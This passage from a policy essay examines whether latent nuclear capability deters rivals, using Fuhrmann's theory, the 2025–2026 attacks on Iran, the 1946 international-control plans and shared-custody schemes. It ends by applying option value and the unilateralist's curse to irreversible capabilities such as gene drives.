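Latency can also change how friendly governments behave. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) studied American cooperative overtures to latent states using event data, which record individual diplomatic acts rather than yearly totals of wars or treaties. States with openly declared laboratory plants received more American cooperation, while those that hid laboratory or pilot plants received less.

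Their explanation is that Washington cannot tell whether a laboratory is for fuel or for weapons, and offers cooperation partly to keep the state from going further. This fits the bargaining argument in *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017), which describes a "sweet spot" of latency for states that want concessions from the United States. A state with too little latency cannot make its threat to build a bomb believable, while one with too much can hardly persuade anyone that it will stop if it gets what it wants.

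South Korea shows how quickly an offer can turn into pressure. In the 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised Washington to make clear that South Korea's whole security relationship with the United States was at stake. Whether a study finds that latency attracts coercion or cooperation depends on whether it counts such warnings or the offers. Mehta and Whitlark worked on one study of each kind, and the later study's findings are compatible with the earlier conclusion.

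### Fuhrmann's theory of when latency deters

Fuhrmann argues that a deterrent threat must meet three requirements. The state must be able to carry out the threat, and its opponent must believe that the state might do so. The opponent must also believe that it will avoid punishment if it holds back. States with deployed nuclear weapons meet the last requirement easily, since hardly anyone expects a nuclear attack in peacetime. A latent state may not, because its rivals may expect it to build a bomb whatever they do.

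He distinguishes three kinds of latent threat:

- In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens to build nuclear weapons but not necessarily to use them. In 1974 the Shah of Iran hinted that his country would have them, and the American ambassador read this as a warning to Israel and Egypt.
- In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a weapon and then use it. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that anyone who attacked his country would drive it to arm and start a third world war.
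- In deterrence by doubt, the rival fears that the state may already have a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq had one. The coalition attacked anyway.

Delay weakens all three. A hasty leader may not think ahead to a bomb that does not yet exist. A more careful one may expect to win the war, or destroy the plants, before the bomb is ready. Even a leader who expects the punishment may discount it because it could come after he has left office. Building a bomb is also expensive and brings sanctions, so a rival may not believe that the state would build one.

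A latent state can reduce these problems if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges and seven have succeeded. Those seven took fifteen years on average to reach a large-scale plant, so a state that already has one is far ahead. A running plant also draws attention. According to Fuhrmann, Belgium could have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina in the early 1980s. Other governments worried about Argentina, which was working on enrichment, but nobody seems to have worried about Belgium, whose reprocessing plant had closed in 1974.

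The dispute must also matter enough to the latent state to justify building a bomb. When Russian aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, Japan could not credibly have threatened to build nuclear weapons in response.

Fuhrmann's other condition is restraint, which means convincing rivals that the state will not build a bomb unless someone attacks or threatens it. A state can show restraint by keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and doing no work on warhead explosives or a test site. A rival deciding whether to attack has to compare the chance that the state will build a bomb if left alone with the chance that it will if attacked. If the rival puts these at 20% and 80%, it expects an attack to make a bomb much more likely, so the state's plants deter an attack. If it puts them at 90% and 50%, it expects bombing the plants to make a bomb less likely, so the plants give it a reason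 to attack.

The chapter combines the conditions as follows.

| Situation of the latent state | Prediction | Threats that could work |
|---|---|---|
| No known enrichment or reprocessing plant | Failure | None |
| Known plant, but little at stake | Failure | None |
| Known plant, high stakes, restraint | Possible success; instability unlikely | Proliferation, delayed attack |
| Known plant, high stakes, no restraint | Possible success; instability possible | Delayed attack, doubt |

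A state that shows restraint by proving it has no bomb can no longer deter enemies by leaving them in doubt. Restraint also does not protect against a quick invasion. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about his book, Fuhrmann (2024) said that a state afraid of being overrun, as Iraq was in 2003, would have to be within days of a bomb for latency to help. Waltz also doubted that weapons factories could stop an aggressor from seizing territory. Fuhrmann expects the benefits of latency to be small and unreliable even when all the conditions hold.

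### Testing the theory

Fuhrmann's most detailed published figures concern political alignment. He measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them acquired a plant. He compared the change in these pairs with the change in similar pairs where neither state acquired one, a method called difference-in-differences. If voting similarity rose by 5 points in the first group and by 2 in the second, the method would attribute 3 points to the plant.

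When the newly latent state was restrained, the rivals' foreign policy positions became 8% to 12% more alike over at least the next six years. When it was racing towards a bomb, they became 10% to 32% less alike. This supports the idea that restraint matters, but a government risks very little with a UN vote, and a rival that votes more agreeably is not necessarily deterred from an attack.

Fuhrmann also found that latent states that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained latent states allied with the United States eventually had more American troops on their soil, which he interprets as Washington reassuring an ally that was getting closer to a bomb. For states that were racing toward a bomb, he found that deterrence was much less reliable and that latency brought arms races and a significant risk of preventive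 attack.

The finding about rivals' weapons programmes is close to what Schell needed, because it suggests that a neighbour's ability to rearm can discourage a state from arming. But Fuhrmann argues that threatening to build weapons if a rival does fails when the rival fears another state more. He argues that North Korea probably expected its first test in 2006 to make South Korea want a bomb, but was more worried about the United States. India's fear of China had a similar effect in 1998.

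Restraint was the hardest variable to measure. Fuhrmann classified each programme by what the latent state did, but deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing. Officials in the same government often disagree about that. He said in 2024 that, partly for this reason, he had come to regard the statistics as secondary to the book's twenty case studies. In ten of them he asked what leaders believed. A secret Brazilian document from 1978, for example, stated that latency increased the country's bargaining power, and Spanish officials in the 1980s thought their nuclear plants would deter countries in North Africa. Such documents are good evidence of why governments wanted latency, but they cannot show that it deterred anyone.

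### Attacks on latent programmes

The clearest failures are attacks on nuclear plants. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants. The best known is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Israel would otherwise have had to sit by while Saddam Hussein made three, four or five bombs. He treated an Iraqi bomb as certain unless Israel acted, and a latent programme becomes a target when a rival government believes this.

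In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria. Fuhrmann notes that Israeli officials were confident it was Syria's only site. In both countries a single raid could set the programme back badly, and neither had a working plant that could make enough fissile material for a bomb. Fuhrmann's theory applies only to countries with such a plant, so the attacks do not count against it.

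The 1981 raid on Osirak may not have had the effect Israel wanted. Fuhrmann describes Iraq as trying very hard to build a weapon from at least 1981 until 1991, when its defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it. Those dates don't show whether this intense effort began before Israel's attack or because of it.

Fuhrmann expected countries with working enrichment plants to be much safer from attack. By that stage a country usually has many sites, and an attacker cannot be sure of finding them all. Brazil, for example, has nine fuel-cycle facilities in four states. A country can also move centrifuges. Before the Gulf War, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried parts of one under a rose bush in his garden. Bombing a running plant might spread radioactivity, and scientists who survive can rebuild within a few years. Fuhrmann wrote that once enrichment or reprocessing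 plants are running, it "may be too late" to attack them without unacceptable consequences.

Iran had all of these advantages. It had at least five important known sites, including an enrichment plant about 300 feet under a mountain at Fordow. It had long experience with centrifuges and might have had secret plants. Israel and the United States still attacked it in June 2025. Fear of releasing radioactivity probably restrained them less than Fuhrmann's argument implies, because that fear protects running reactors much better than centrifuge halls, where the uranium is only weakly radioactive.

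### Iran as the hard case

By the autumn of 2023 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* tests Fuhrmann's theory against the next two years and concludes that Iran arguably met all of his conditions. It could make fissile material, its vital interests were at risk, and its intentions were not clearly military. Until mid-2024 American intelligence agencies judged that it was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Under the theory, Iran's latency should therefore have protected it.

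After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and war spread through the region, Iran visibly expanded its ability to make weapons-grade uranium. Its officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if others crossed certain lines. According to the study, these moves probably helped at first to discourage a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allied militias and to soften diplomatic pressure.

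Iran's position worsened during 2024 as its missiles and militias lost much of their value as a deterrent. Its leaders seem to have decided that continuing to advertise the nuclear programme might provoke an attack. They tried to lower tensions while quietly advancing work on weapons. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril*, an interview about the study, Brewer (2026) says that if there was ever a time for Iran to build a bomb or threaten to, this was probably it, but doing so could have brought on the attack it hoped to avoid.

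Defenders of the theory can answer that Iran was not restrained enough. It held uranium enriched to 60%, had run a secret weapons programme until 2003, and belonged to the group Narang calls hard hedgers. In terms of the earlier calculation, Israel's leaders may have put the chance of an Iranian bomb so high that an attack seemed likely to lower it. Fuhrmann noted in 2024 that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, saw Iran's intentions differently from some other Israeli officials. *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of another of his talks published by SMA, a research programme for the US military, lists preventive strikes among the dangers for states that actively pursue weapons. Fuhrmann gave that talk on 21 May 2025, a few weeks before the attack on Iran.

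This answer is reasonable, but if analysts decide that a state lacked restraint because someone attacked it, the theory can never be shown to be wrong. A fair test would classify Iran using only what people knew before June 2025, and on that evidence the classification was disputed. The safest conclusion is that the most frightened rival's view of a state's restraint matters more than an impartial observer's. A state with a hostile neighbour may be unable to show enough restraint without giving up its plants.

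The timing of the attack also suggests that latency did less to deter Israel than Iran had hoped. Iran had run centrifuges for nearly two decades without an open military attack on its enrichment plants. During most of that time it also had missiles and militias that could have hurt Israel badly in return. Israel attacked after these had weakened, even though Iran was closer to a bomb than ever. If Iran's threshold status had been the main deterrent, the weakening of its missiles and militias should have mattered less. National Security Journal reports that analysts at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies also concluded that this status failed to deter Israel in June 2025.

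Iran also did not carry out the punishment it had threatened. The United States and Israel began a second, larger war on 28 February 2026, more than eight months after the first attack. According to The Diplomatic Insight's *The Iran War Has Broken Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, even Iran's adversaries judged that it had not yet built a weapon. A state that needs months to rebuild may never get the chance if a superior air force is watching. This is a problem for Schell's plan, in which a country responds to aggression by producing nuclear weapons again, because Iran's enemies were able to keep bombing its production sites.

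North Korea's survival is partly evidence that a latent state can be safe if it has some other way to retaliate at once. It avoided attack even before its first nuclear test, when it had thousands of guns within range of Seoul. In the early 2000s, also before the test, officials showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a jar of plutonium and told his group that they had now seen the country's deterrent. The Diplomatic Insight contrasts Iran with North Korea, which built a bomb and has not been attacked. This popular comparison is weakened by the years in which North Korea avoided attack without a tested bomb.

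In August 2026 the magazine War on the Rocks asked Fuhrmann to revisit his 2025 article on the subject. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) called the path "rocky and uncertain" but kept his three conditions. He still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to benefit, since each can make fissile material and few if any observers think it is racing to build a bomb. He suggested that American allies could aim their latent threats at adversaries such as China.

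Those three countries fit the theory well but would be poor tests of it, because the United States protects all of them. If nobody attacks Germany, the reason may be its alliance rather than its centrifuges. Iran was a better test because no ally was willing to fight for it. States in that position would most need latency to deter attacks.

The outcome in Iran is also still unknown. Global Security Review's *The Iran War and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that in mid-June the United States and Iran announced a framework for ending the war. If Iran now builds a weapon, its 2024 threat will prove sincere, but Iran will have acted too late to prevent two wars. Other threshold states could conclude that they should hurry or stay much further from a bomb.

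### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 22 of the 31 countries built at least one enrichment plant for military reasons, and states with military worries are more likely to get into conflicts whether or not they enrich. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, used the dataset to study why latency spreads. In many of its models, states with nuclear-armed neighbours were more likely to become latent. If dangerous surroundings lead states to build plants, a simple comparison of latent and non-latent states will make latency look less protective than it is.

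Foreign help could bias the results in the opposite direction, making latency look more protective than it is. The same dataset records that 27 of the 31 countries had foreign help with at least one plant, and a country with friends willing to share such technology may also have friends willing to defend it. Matching latent states with similar non-latent ones, as Fuhrmann did, removes only the differences that researchers can measure, which do not include a government's private fears or a secret promise from an ally.

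The sample is also small. Only ten countries reached full latency and stopped there, and they include both American allies and American enemies. Attacks on their plants are rare, so one new war can change the results considerably. Fuhrmann's main statistical test stops in 2010, so it covers none of Iran's experience since 2023.

Every latent state in the data has existed while other countries had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann thinks his findings give some reason to believe that deterrence would still work if all nine nuclear powers disarmed, but he says his book alone cannot settle whether such a world would be safer. Some of the restraint he observed depended on other countries' nuclear weapons, as it did in Japan. South Korea stayed non-nuclear partly because a nuclear-armed ally promised to protect it as long as it complied and threatened to withdraw support if it did not.

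## Shared custody of dormant capabilities

Most latent states have run their own plants, so their rivals have had to guess what they intended to do with them. Under shared custody, no state would hold or control a dormant capability alone, which would leave rivals less to guess. The first and most ambitious proposal of this kind, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), would have made an international authority the owner of every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, including the American ones.

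The five consultants worked for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Their physicist, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

### Why the consultants trusted neither inspectors nor guards

The consultants unanimously rejected the first option they considered, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check national nuclear industries. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. They would have to check individual workers as well as accounts and instruments. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job and called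 its rewards "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

International ownership would make the inspectors' job much simpler. If only the Atomic Development Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also do research, which would attract good scientists. States could keep the safer activities, including power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which people then believed could not be used in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations, point out that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible.

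Each of the Authority's plants would still be within reach of the host country's army. A guard force strong enough to hold a plant against that army would amount to an occupation. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token", and proposed spreading the plants among nations instead. In 1946 the main plants were all in the United States, so other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The Authority would build similar plants elsewhere, in places chosen for strategic balance. A host country could pick the site within its borders and would receive the electricity.

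If one host country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize the plants on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would make its plants as hard to misuse as possible and hold only small stocks of dangerous material. The report also called for danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid".

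Ford treats the 1946 plan as the earliest version of the argument that potential weapons can deter actual ones, an argument Schell later built on. The plan is stronger than Schell's in one respect. David Kay feared that governments would rather not find a violation. Such governments can dispute ambiguous evidence from an inspection, but they would find it much harder to ignore an army that had expelled an international staff.

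The balance has weaknesses too. A country without a plant has nothing to seize and must rely on a country that has one. If one host seized its plant, the others could reply in kind only by taking over the Authority's plants in their own territory, which would destroy the Authority. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted this and assured American readers that a seizure elsewhere would leave time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare".

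Secret preparation is a more serious problem. Suppose two host states would each normally need a year to build a first bomb after seizing a plant, but one has secretly prepared the other components and needs only six months. It seizes its plant, and its rival learns of this the next day and immediately seizes its own. By the formula for the advantage window, the first state would still have the only bomb for about six months. Inspectors would therefore still have to search for secret workshops.

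### What the Baruch Plan changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority and the spread of plants. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add enforcement. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

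Baruch put punishment at the centre of his plan. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, lists five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance, among them the seizure of an Authority plant. It also proposes that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch's reason was lack of time, since he estimated that a state could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared secretly. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said, though he added that presumably nobody would start a war with only one bomb.

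Critics thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, even with war, whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. They were probably right, because in 1946 the Council had no forces of its own and any punishment would have come from national armies.

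Zaidi and Dafoe describe two further changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he put a survey of Soviet uranium resources at the start of the process. The survey mattered more to Moscow because it would have required the Soviet Union to reveal a secret before the United States gave anything up.

### Why the plan failed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. They would punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

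The American plan was just as lopsided in the other direction. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter to Barnard and colleagues' report that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. The consultants added that if the plan broke down during the transition, the country would be in a "favorable position", because the plants would still be on its soil. The balance that was supposed to make seizure pointless would therefore exist only at the end of the transition, and until then the United States would have far more to seize than anyone else. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

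Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any monitoring system could have satisfied both sides. Access thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their country's existence. The same conflict between inspection and protection arises with national virtual arsenals.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much, either. Many American officials expected to stay ahead in atomic weapons for years, and wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe as American troops went home. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay on documents from his files, he approved an offer of international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for omitting it. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain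 Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

On 31 December 1946 the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. For that reason, and because no state ever hosted an Authority plant, the failure is poor evidence about whether spreading plants among nations would deter seizure.

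### Warheads under a rival's observation

Later proposals asked governments to give up much less. In the 1990s Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, proposed "strategic escrow." The United States would take perhaps a thousand warheads off their missiles, store them some distance away, and invite Russian observers to count them as they arrived and report any that were removed. It would go first, without waiting for a treaty, and hope that Russia did the same.

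The observers could not stop the Americans from taking the warheads back. Escrow therefore shares information about the weapons but not control of them, and it is the weakest form of shared custody.

Schelling worried that stored warheads give an enemy more targets. He thought such schemes threatened American forces' protection against surprise attack. By his account, making those forces reasonably safe had taken about two decades, beginning seriously in 1957. He also wanted someone to simulate the logistics of returning the warheads in a crisis, including what the enemy "or international referees" would see at each stage.

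The difficulty is clearest if a government decides in a crisis that it needs its warheads back. Suppose the trip to the missiles and the refitting take three days, and the observers report the first lorry within an hour. For nearly three days, the rival then knows that the warheads are on the move and can't yet be fired, and it may be tempted to attack the roads. Early detection helps a rival that wants to strike as much as one that wants to negotiate.

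Turner's first step would have avoided most of this danger because the United States would have kept thousands of other warheads ready for use. Schelling's objection becomes decisive only when the last ready weapons go into storage, so escrow is better suited to reducing large arsenals than to protecting a world with no arsenals.

### An international nuclear force

An international body could instead keep a few finished weapons to deter or answer a breakout. Perkovich and Acton raise this possibility as a question, alongside virtual arsenals, in their chapter on hedging. Keeping these weapons would remove the advantage window, because a state that broke the ban would never face an unarmed world, but somebody would have to decide when to fire them.

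Suppose five governments control the force and decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to retaliate after a real nuclear attack. If all five must agree, the chance of retaliation is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any three are enough, it rises to about 94%. But requiring fewer governments to agree also makes a mistaken launch more likely. If each government has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to fire after a false alarm, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least three do is nearly 1 in 100.

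The veto also matters much more here than it did in 1946. Wallace could say that states would act on their own if the Security Council did not, but in a disarmed world the international force would have the only ready nuclear weapons. If one of the five governments had a veto and broke the ban, the force could never legally fire at it.

NATO came close to trying something similar in the early 1960s, when the United States proposed a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews drawn from several member countries. The mixed crews would have made it hard for one nation's sailors to take over a ship. But the United States meant to keep a veto over firing, so the plan did little to reassure Europeans who doubted that an American president would use nuclear weapons for them. The plan faded after 1964.

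Mixed crews and electronic locks could delay a government that seized the force's weapons, but its technicians could still remove the plutonium and use it in a warhead of their own. Hiding the weapons on submarines would make seizure by an outside army unlikely, but the force would then depend on the loyalty of its crews.

### Fuel plants with several owners

Shared ownership has gone furthest in the civil fuel industry. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations, under a treaty they signed at Almelo in 1970. A committee of the three governments oversees the company, which has a plant in each country and another in New Mexico. If Germany seized the plant at Gronau, the Dutch would still have one at Almelo and the British one at Capenhurst.

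That is fairly close to the balance of 1946. But Urenco's peaceful record doesn't show that the balance deters anyone, because the three countries are allies and Britain has its own nuclear weapons. Urenco is better evidence that governments can run a sensitive plant together for decades when they already trust one another.

Urenco's early history also shows how joint work can spread knowledge. A. Q. Khan worked for a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, a centrifuge company, and in 1974 he helped translate secret German documents there. He could read the German designs because the two countries had pooled their work. Urenco supplies centrifuges to its American plant under a "black box" arrangement, which keeps their design from the host country.

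A state can also own part of a plant abroad. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company. After the 1979 revolution Iran and France quarrelled for years over money and fuel, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. This arrangement keeps a part-owner from seizing the plant, but it also lets the host cut off the part-owner's supply.

The IAEA fuel bank addresses that fear without giving any country an enrichment plant. The agency owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored since 2019 at a metal works in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets the agency's conditions. Kazakhstan could seize the uranium, but it has no enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material. The bank can weaken the commercial case for national enrichment,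 but it offers nothing to a government that also wants the option of building weapons.

Proposals for a consortium with Iran are meant to satisfy such a government. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad offered foreign companies a part in Iran's enrichment programme in 2005. In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that could include Gulf states. Iran insisted that the consortium enrich uranium on Iranian soil, while the United States wanted enrichment there to end. Israel attacked Iran in June, before the negotiators had agreed on a location. The two governments returned to the idea in talks in early 2026, which ended in a second war.

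The argument over location was about who could seize the plant. If it stood in Iran, the partners could withdraw their staff, money and spare parts, but the Iranian government would keep working centrifuges. If it stood across the Gulf, Iran would be in the same position as it was with Eurodif. Black-box machines would help less than they do in New Mexico, since Iran already knows how to build centrifuges. Working at the joint plant could also keep Iranian technicians in practice for a secret one.

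Foreign staff might also deter an attack, since Israel would probably hesitate to bomb a building with Saudi or Emirati engineers inside. This would protect Iran from a preventive attack if it were honest, but it would also protect Iran if it were cheating, until the engineers left.

The arrangements compare as follows. The first time is Baruch's estimate, and the others are rough.

| Arrangement | Who could seize it | Who could block its use | Who could see inside | From seizure to a first weapon |
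|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority plants of 1946 | Each host, but only on its own soil | The Authority, until a seizure | The Authority's international staff | 12 months, or less with secret preparation |
| Warheads in escrow | The owner, which already controls the store | Nobody | Foreign observers | Days |
| International nuclear force | A host country or a disloyal crew | Any member with a veto | Officers from the member states | Hours to months, depending on the locks |
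| Urenco | The host of each plant | The partner governments | The partners and international inspectors | Months |
| IAEA fuel bank | Kazakhstan | The IAEA, through its conditions of sale | The IAEA | Years, without an enrichment plant |
| Consortium plant in Iran | Iran | The partners, by withdrawing | The partners and the IAEA | Weeks for the uranium, probably months for the weapon |

A fuel bank is slow to misuse because it only stores fuel. Plants and stored warheads are more useful to their owners, and a state that seized them would be much closer to a weapon. In every arrangement except the international force, outsiders cannot block a host or owner once it decides to use its own troops. They have only the warning and the time that follows it.

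### Earlier warning, less time

Joint custody can give outsiders earlier warning and still leave them less time to act. Suppose a country has closed its enrichment plant and would need 180 days to reopen it and make a first weapon. Inspectors, who visit periodically, would discover the work after 10 days, leaving 170 days to respond. Its neighbours offer to replace the closed plant with a running one that they would help to staff. The foreign staff would report a seizure within a day, because the host would have to expel them. But with a running plant, the host could have a weapon in 30 days, leaving about 29 days to respond.

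Subtracting the detection delay from the building time gives the days that outsiders have left to act:

| | National staff, detection after 10 days | Joint staff, detection after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Closed plant, weapon in 180 days | 170 days | 179 days |
| Running plant, weapon in 30 days | 20 days | 29 days |

If the neighbours accepted the offer, they would learn of a violation nine days sooner but have 141 fewer days to respond. If the country already runs its own plant, however, joint staffing gives them more time to respond, 29 days instead of 20.

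For this reason, a consortium in Iran made more sense in May 2025 than it did a year later. While Iran's own plants were running, foreign staff would have given more warning of a move toward a weapon, with little added risk. If bombing has left Iran many months from a weapon, a new joint plant on its soil would shorten that time. The case for building one would be stronger if outsiders believed that Iran had a secret plant and would give it up in exchange.

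The trade also depends on how quickly outsiders can act. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of missing the work at the closed plant altogether, but there is only a 1% chance that a seizure of the joint plant would go unnoticed. If the neighbours are ready to destroy a seized plant within 20 days, the joint plant is safer, because they would fail to stop a breakout 1% of the time instead of 10%. If they rely on sanctions that take 90 days to work, the joint plant is far worse, because they would always be too late. A government should therefore accept a running joint plant only if it has already decided what it would do in the first month after a seizure and has the means to do it.

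Between two rivals, the location of the plants matters even more. If both have closed plants and need 180 days to build a weapon, the first to start gains a 10-day window. If one rival hosts the only running joint plant, it can have a weapon in 30 days while the other still needs 180, and its window grows to 151 days. A second joint plant on the other rival's soil cuts the window to one day, so the consultants of 1946 were right to insist on spreading the plants. But with two running plants, both rivals could be armed a month after the agreement broke down, and diplomats would have five months less to prevent it than with closed plants.

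The safest arrangement in the table is a closed plant with joint staff, which leaves outsiders 179 days to respond. The host would need another source of fuel, which foreign suppliers and the IAEA bank could provide. Staffing the plant would be harder. Foreign engineers would spend years watching idle machines, much the same "dreary task" that the consultants thought no able person would accept, and their governments might eventually stop sending good ones.

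## Whether dormancy works for other irreversible capabilities

Nearly every argument for dormant nuclear arsenals concerns what rivals would do to one another. Another reason to keep a dangerous capability without using it is that people may not yet know whether using it would be wise, and this would hold even under a single world government. Nobody can recall an insect released with a gene that spreads by itself, and a laboratory that destroys the last samples of a virus may never get them back. If people expect to know more later, they have a reason to put off both the release and the destruction.

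The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed postponement on the largest scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. The first is existential security, which he describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). Existential risk is the danger of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the second phase, the long reflection, people would take their time to work out what they want, and in the third they would act on the answer. *What is the "long reflection"?* lists suggested lengths for the second phase, from centuries to millions of years.

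Ord and MacAskill's proposal for a long reflection fits dormancy better than it fits use or abolition, though they were not writing about virtual arsenals. People in a long reflection would avoid using a capability with permanent effects and would hesitate to destroy one they might later want.

### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more knowledge. Gene drives are a good example of where it matters. A gene drive passes an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene reaches about half. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that gene drives might make mosquitoes unable to spread malaria but might also harm genetic diversity, and that scientists disagree about both the benefits and the risks.

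Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing the drive has a 30% chance of doing good, worth +100, and a 70% chance of doing harm, worth −200. Releasing it now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 200, or −110. Destroying it and never making another is worth 0. If people wait until they know whether it would do good or harm, they release it only if it would do good, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 100, or +30.

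But somebody may release the drive before the answer is known. Let *q* be the chance of that. Waiting is then worth 30(1 − *q*) − 110*q*, or 30 − 140*q*, so it beats abolition only if *q* is below 30/140, about 21%. That limit covers the whole wait and all the holders combined, so the longer the wait, the smaller the yearly risk each holder can pose.

| Length of the wait | Highest yearly risk, one holder | Highest yearly risk, each of five independent holders |
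|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.4% | 0.48% |
| 100 years | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 years | 0.024% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0024% | 0.0005% |

A steady yearly risk of 0.24%, which is just tolerable for a century, makes early release about 91% likely over a thousand years. This is why Ord wants the risk to stay low, and Rendall made the same point about nuclear war. If the yearly risk instead halved every century, all the later centuries together would add only as much risk as the first. The total would then stay tolerable however long the wait lasted, provided the yearly risk began below about 0.12%.

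The value of +30 also depends on people eventually deciding correctly. If their verdict is right only 90% of the time, waiting is worth 27 − 14, or +13, and the limit on *q* falls to about 11%. If it is right 80% of the time, acting on it is worth −4, and they would do better not to release the drive whatever the verdict. Delay can also reduce the benefit of a good release, because people keep dying of malaria in the meantime. If a good release is worth only +60 by the time it happens, waiting is worth +18 even if the verdict is always right, and the limit is about 14%.

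An authority guarding the drive would need great power to stop every possible user for centuries, and it might be hard to remove. Dormancy is meant to keep choices open, but it could leave people unable to change how they are governed.

### The most hopeful holder decides

The five holders in the table act independently, so the one with the most favourable estimate of the results can decide for all of them. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. In their example, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the planet cools. The larger the group, the more mistaken the most favourable estimate is likely to be.

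In their model, each holder's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error. Let *p* be the chance that one holder's error makes a harmful act look good. With *n* independent holders, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true value is one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) below zero, *p* is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken act is then 29% with two holders, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

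In the gene drive case, holders whose estimates are typically off by 110 must judge an act worth −110. With even two holders, the chance that at least one would act exceeds the 21% limit the first time they consider the question. The holders in the model are neither selfish nor afraid of a rival. Unlike a reconstitution race, which requires at least one frightened or ambitious government, the unilateralist's curse can arise whenever sincere people disagree.

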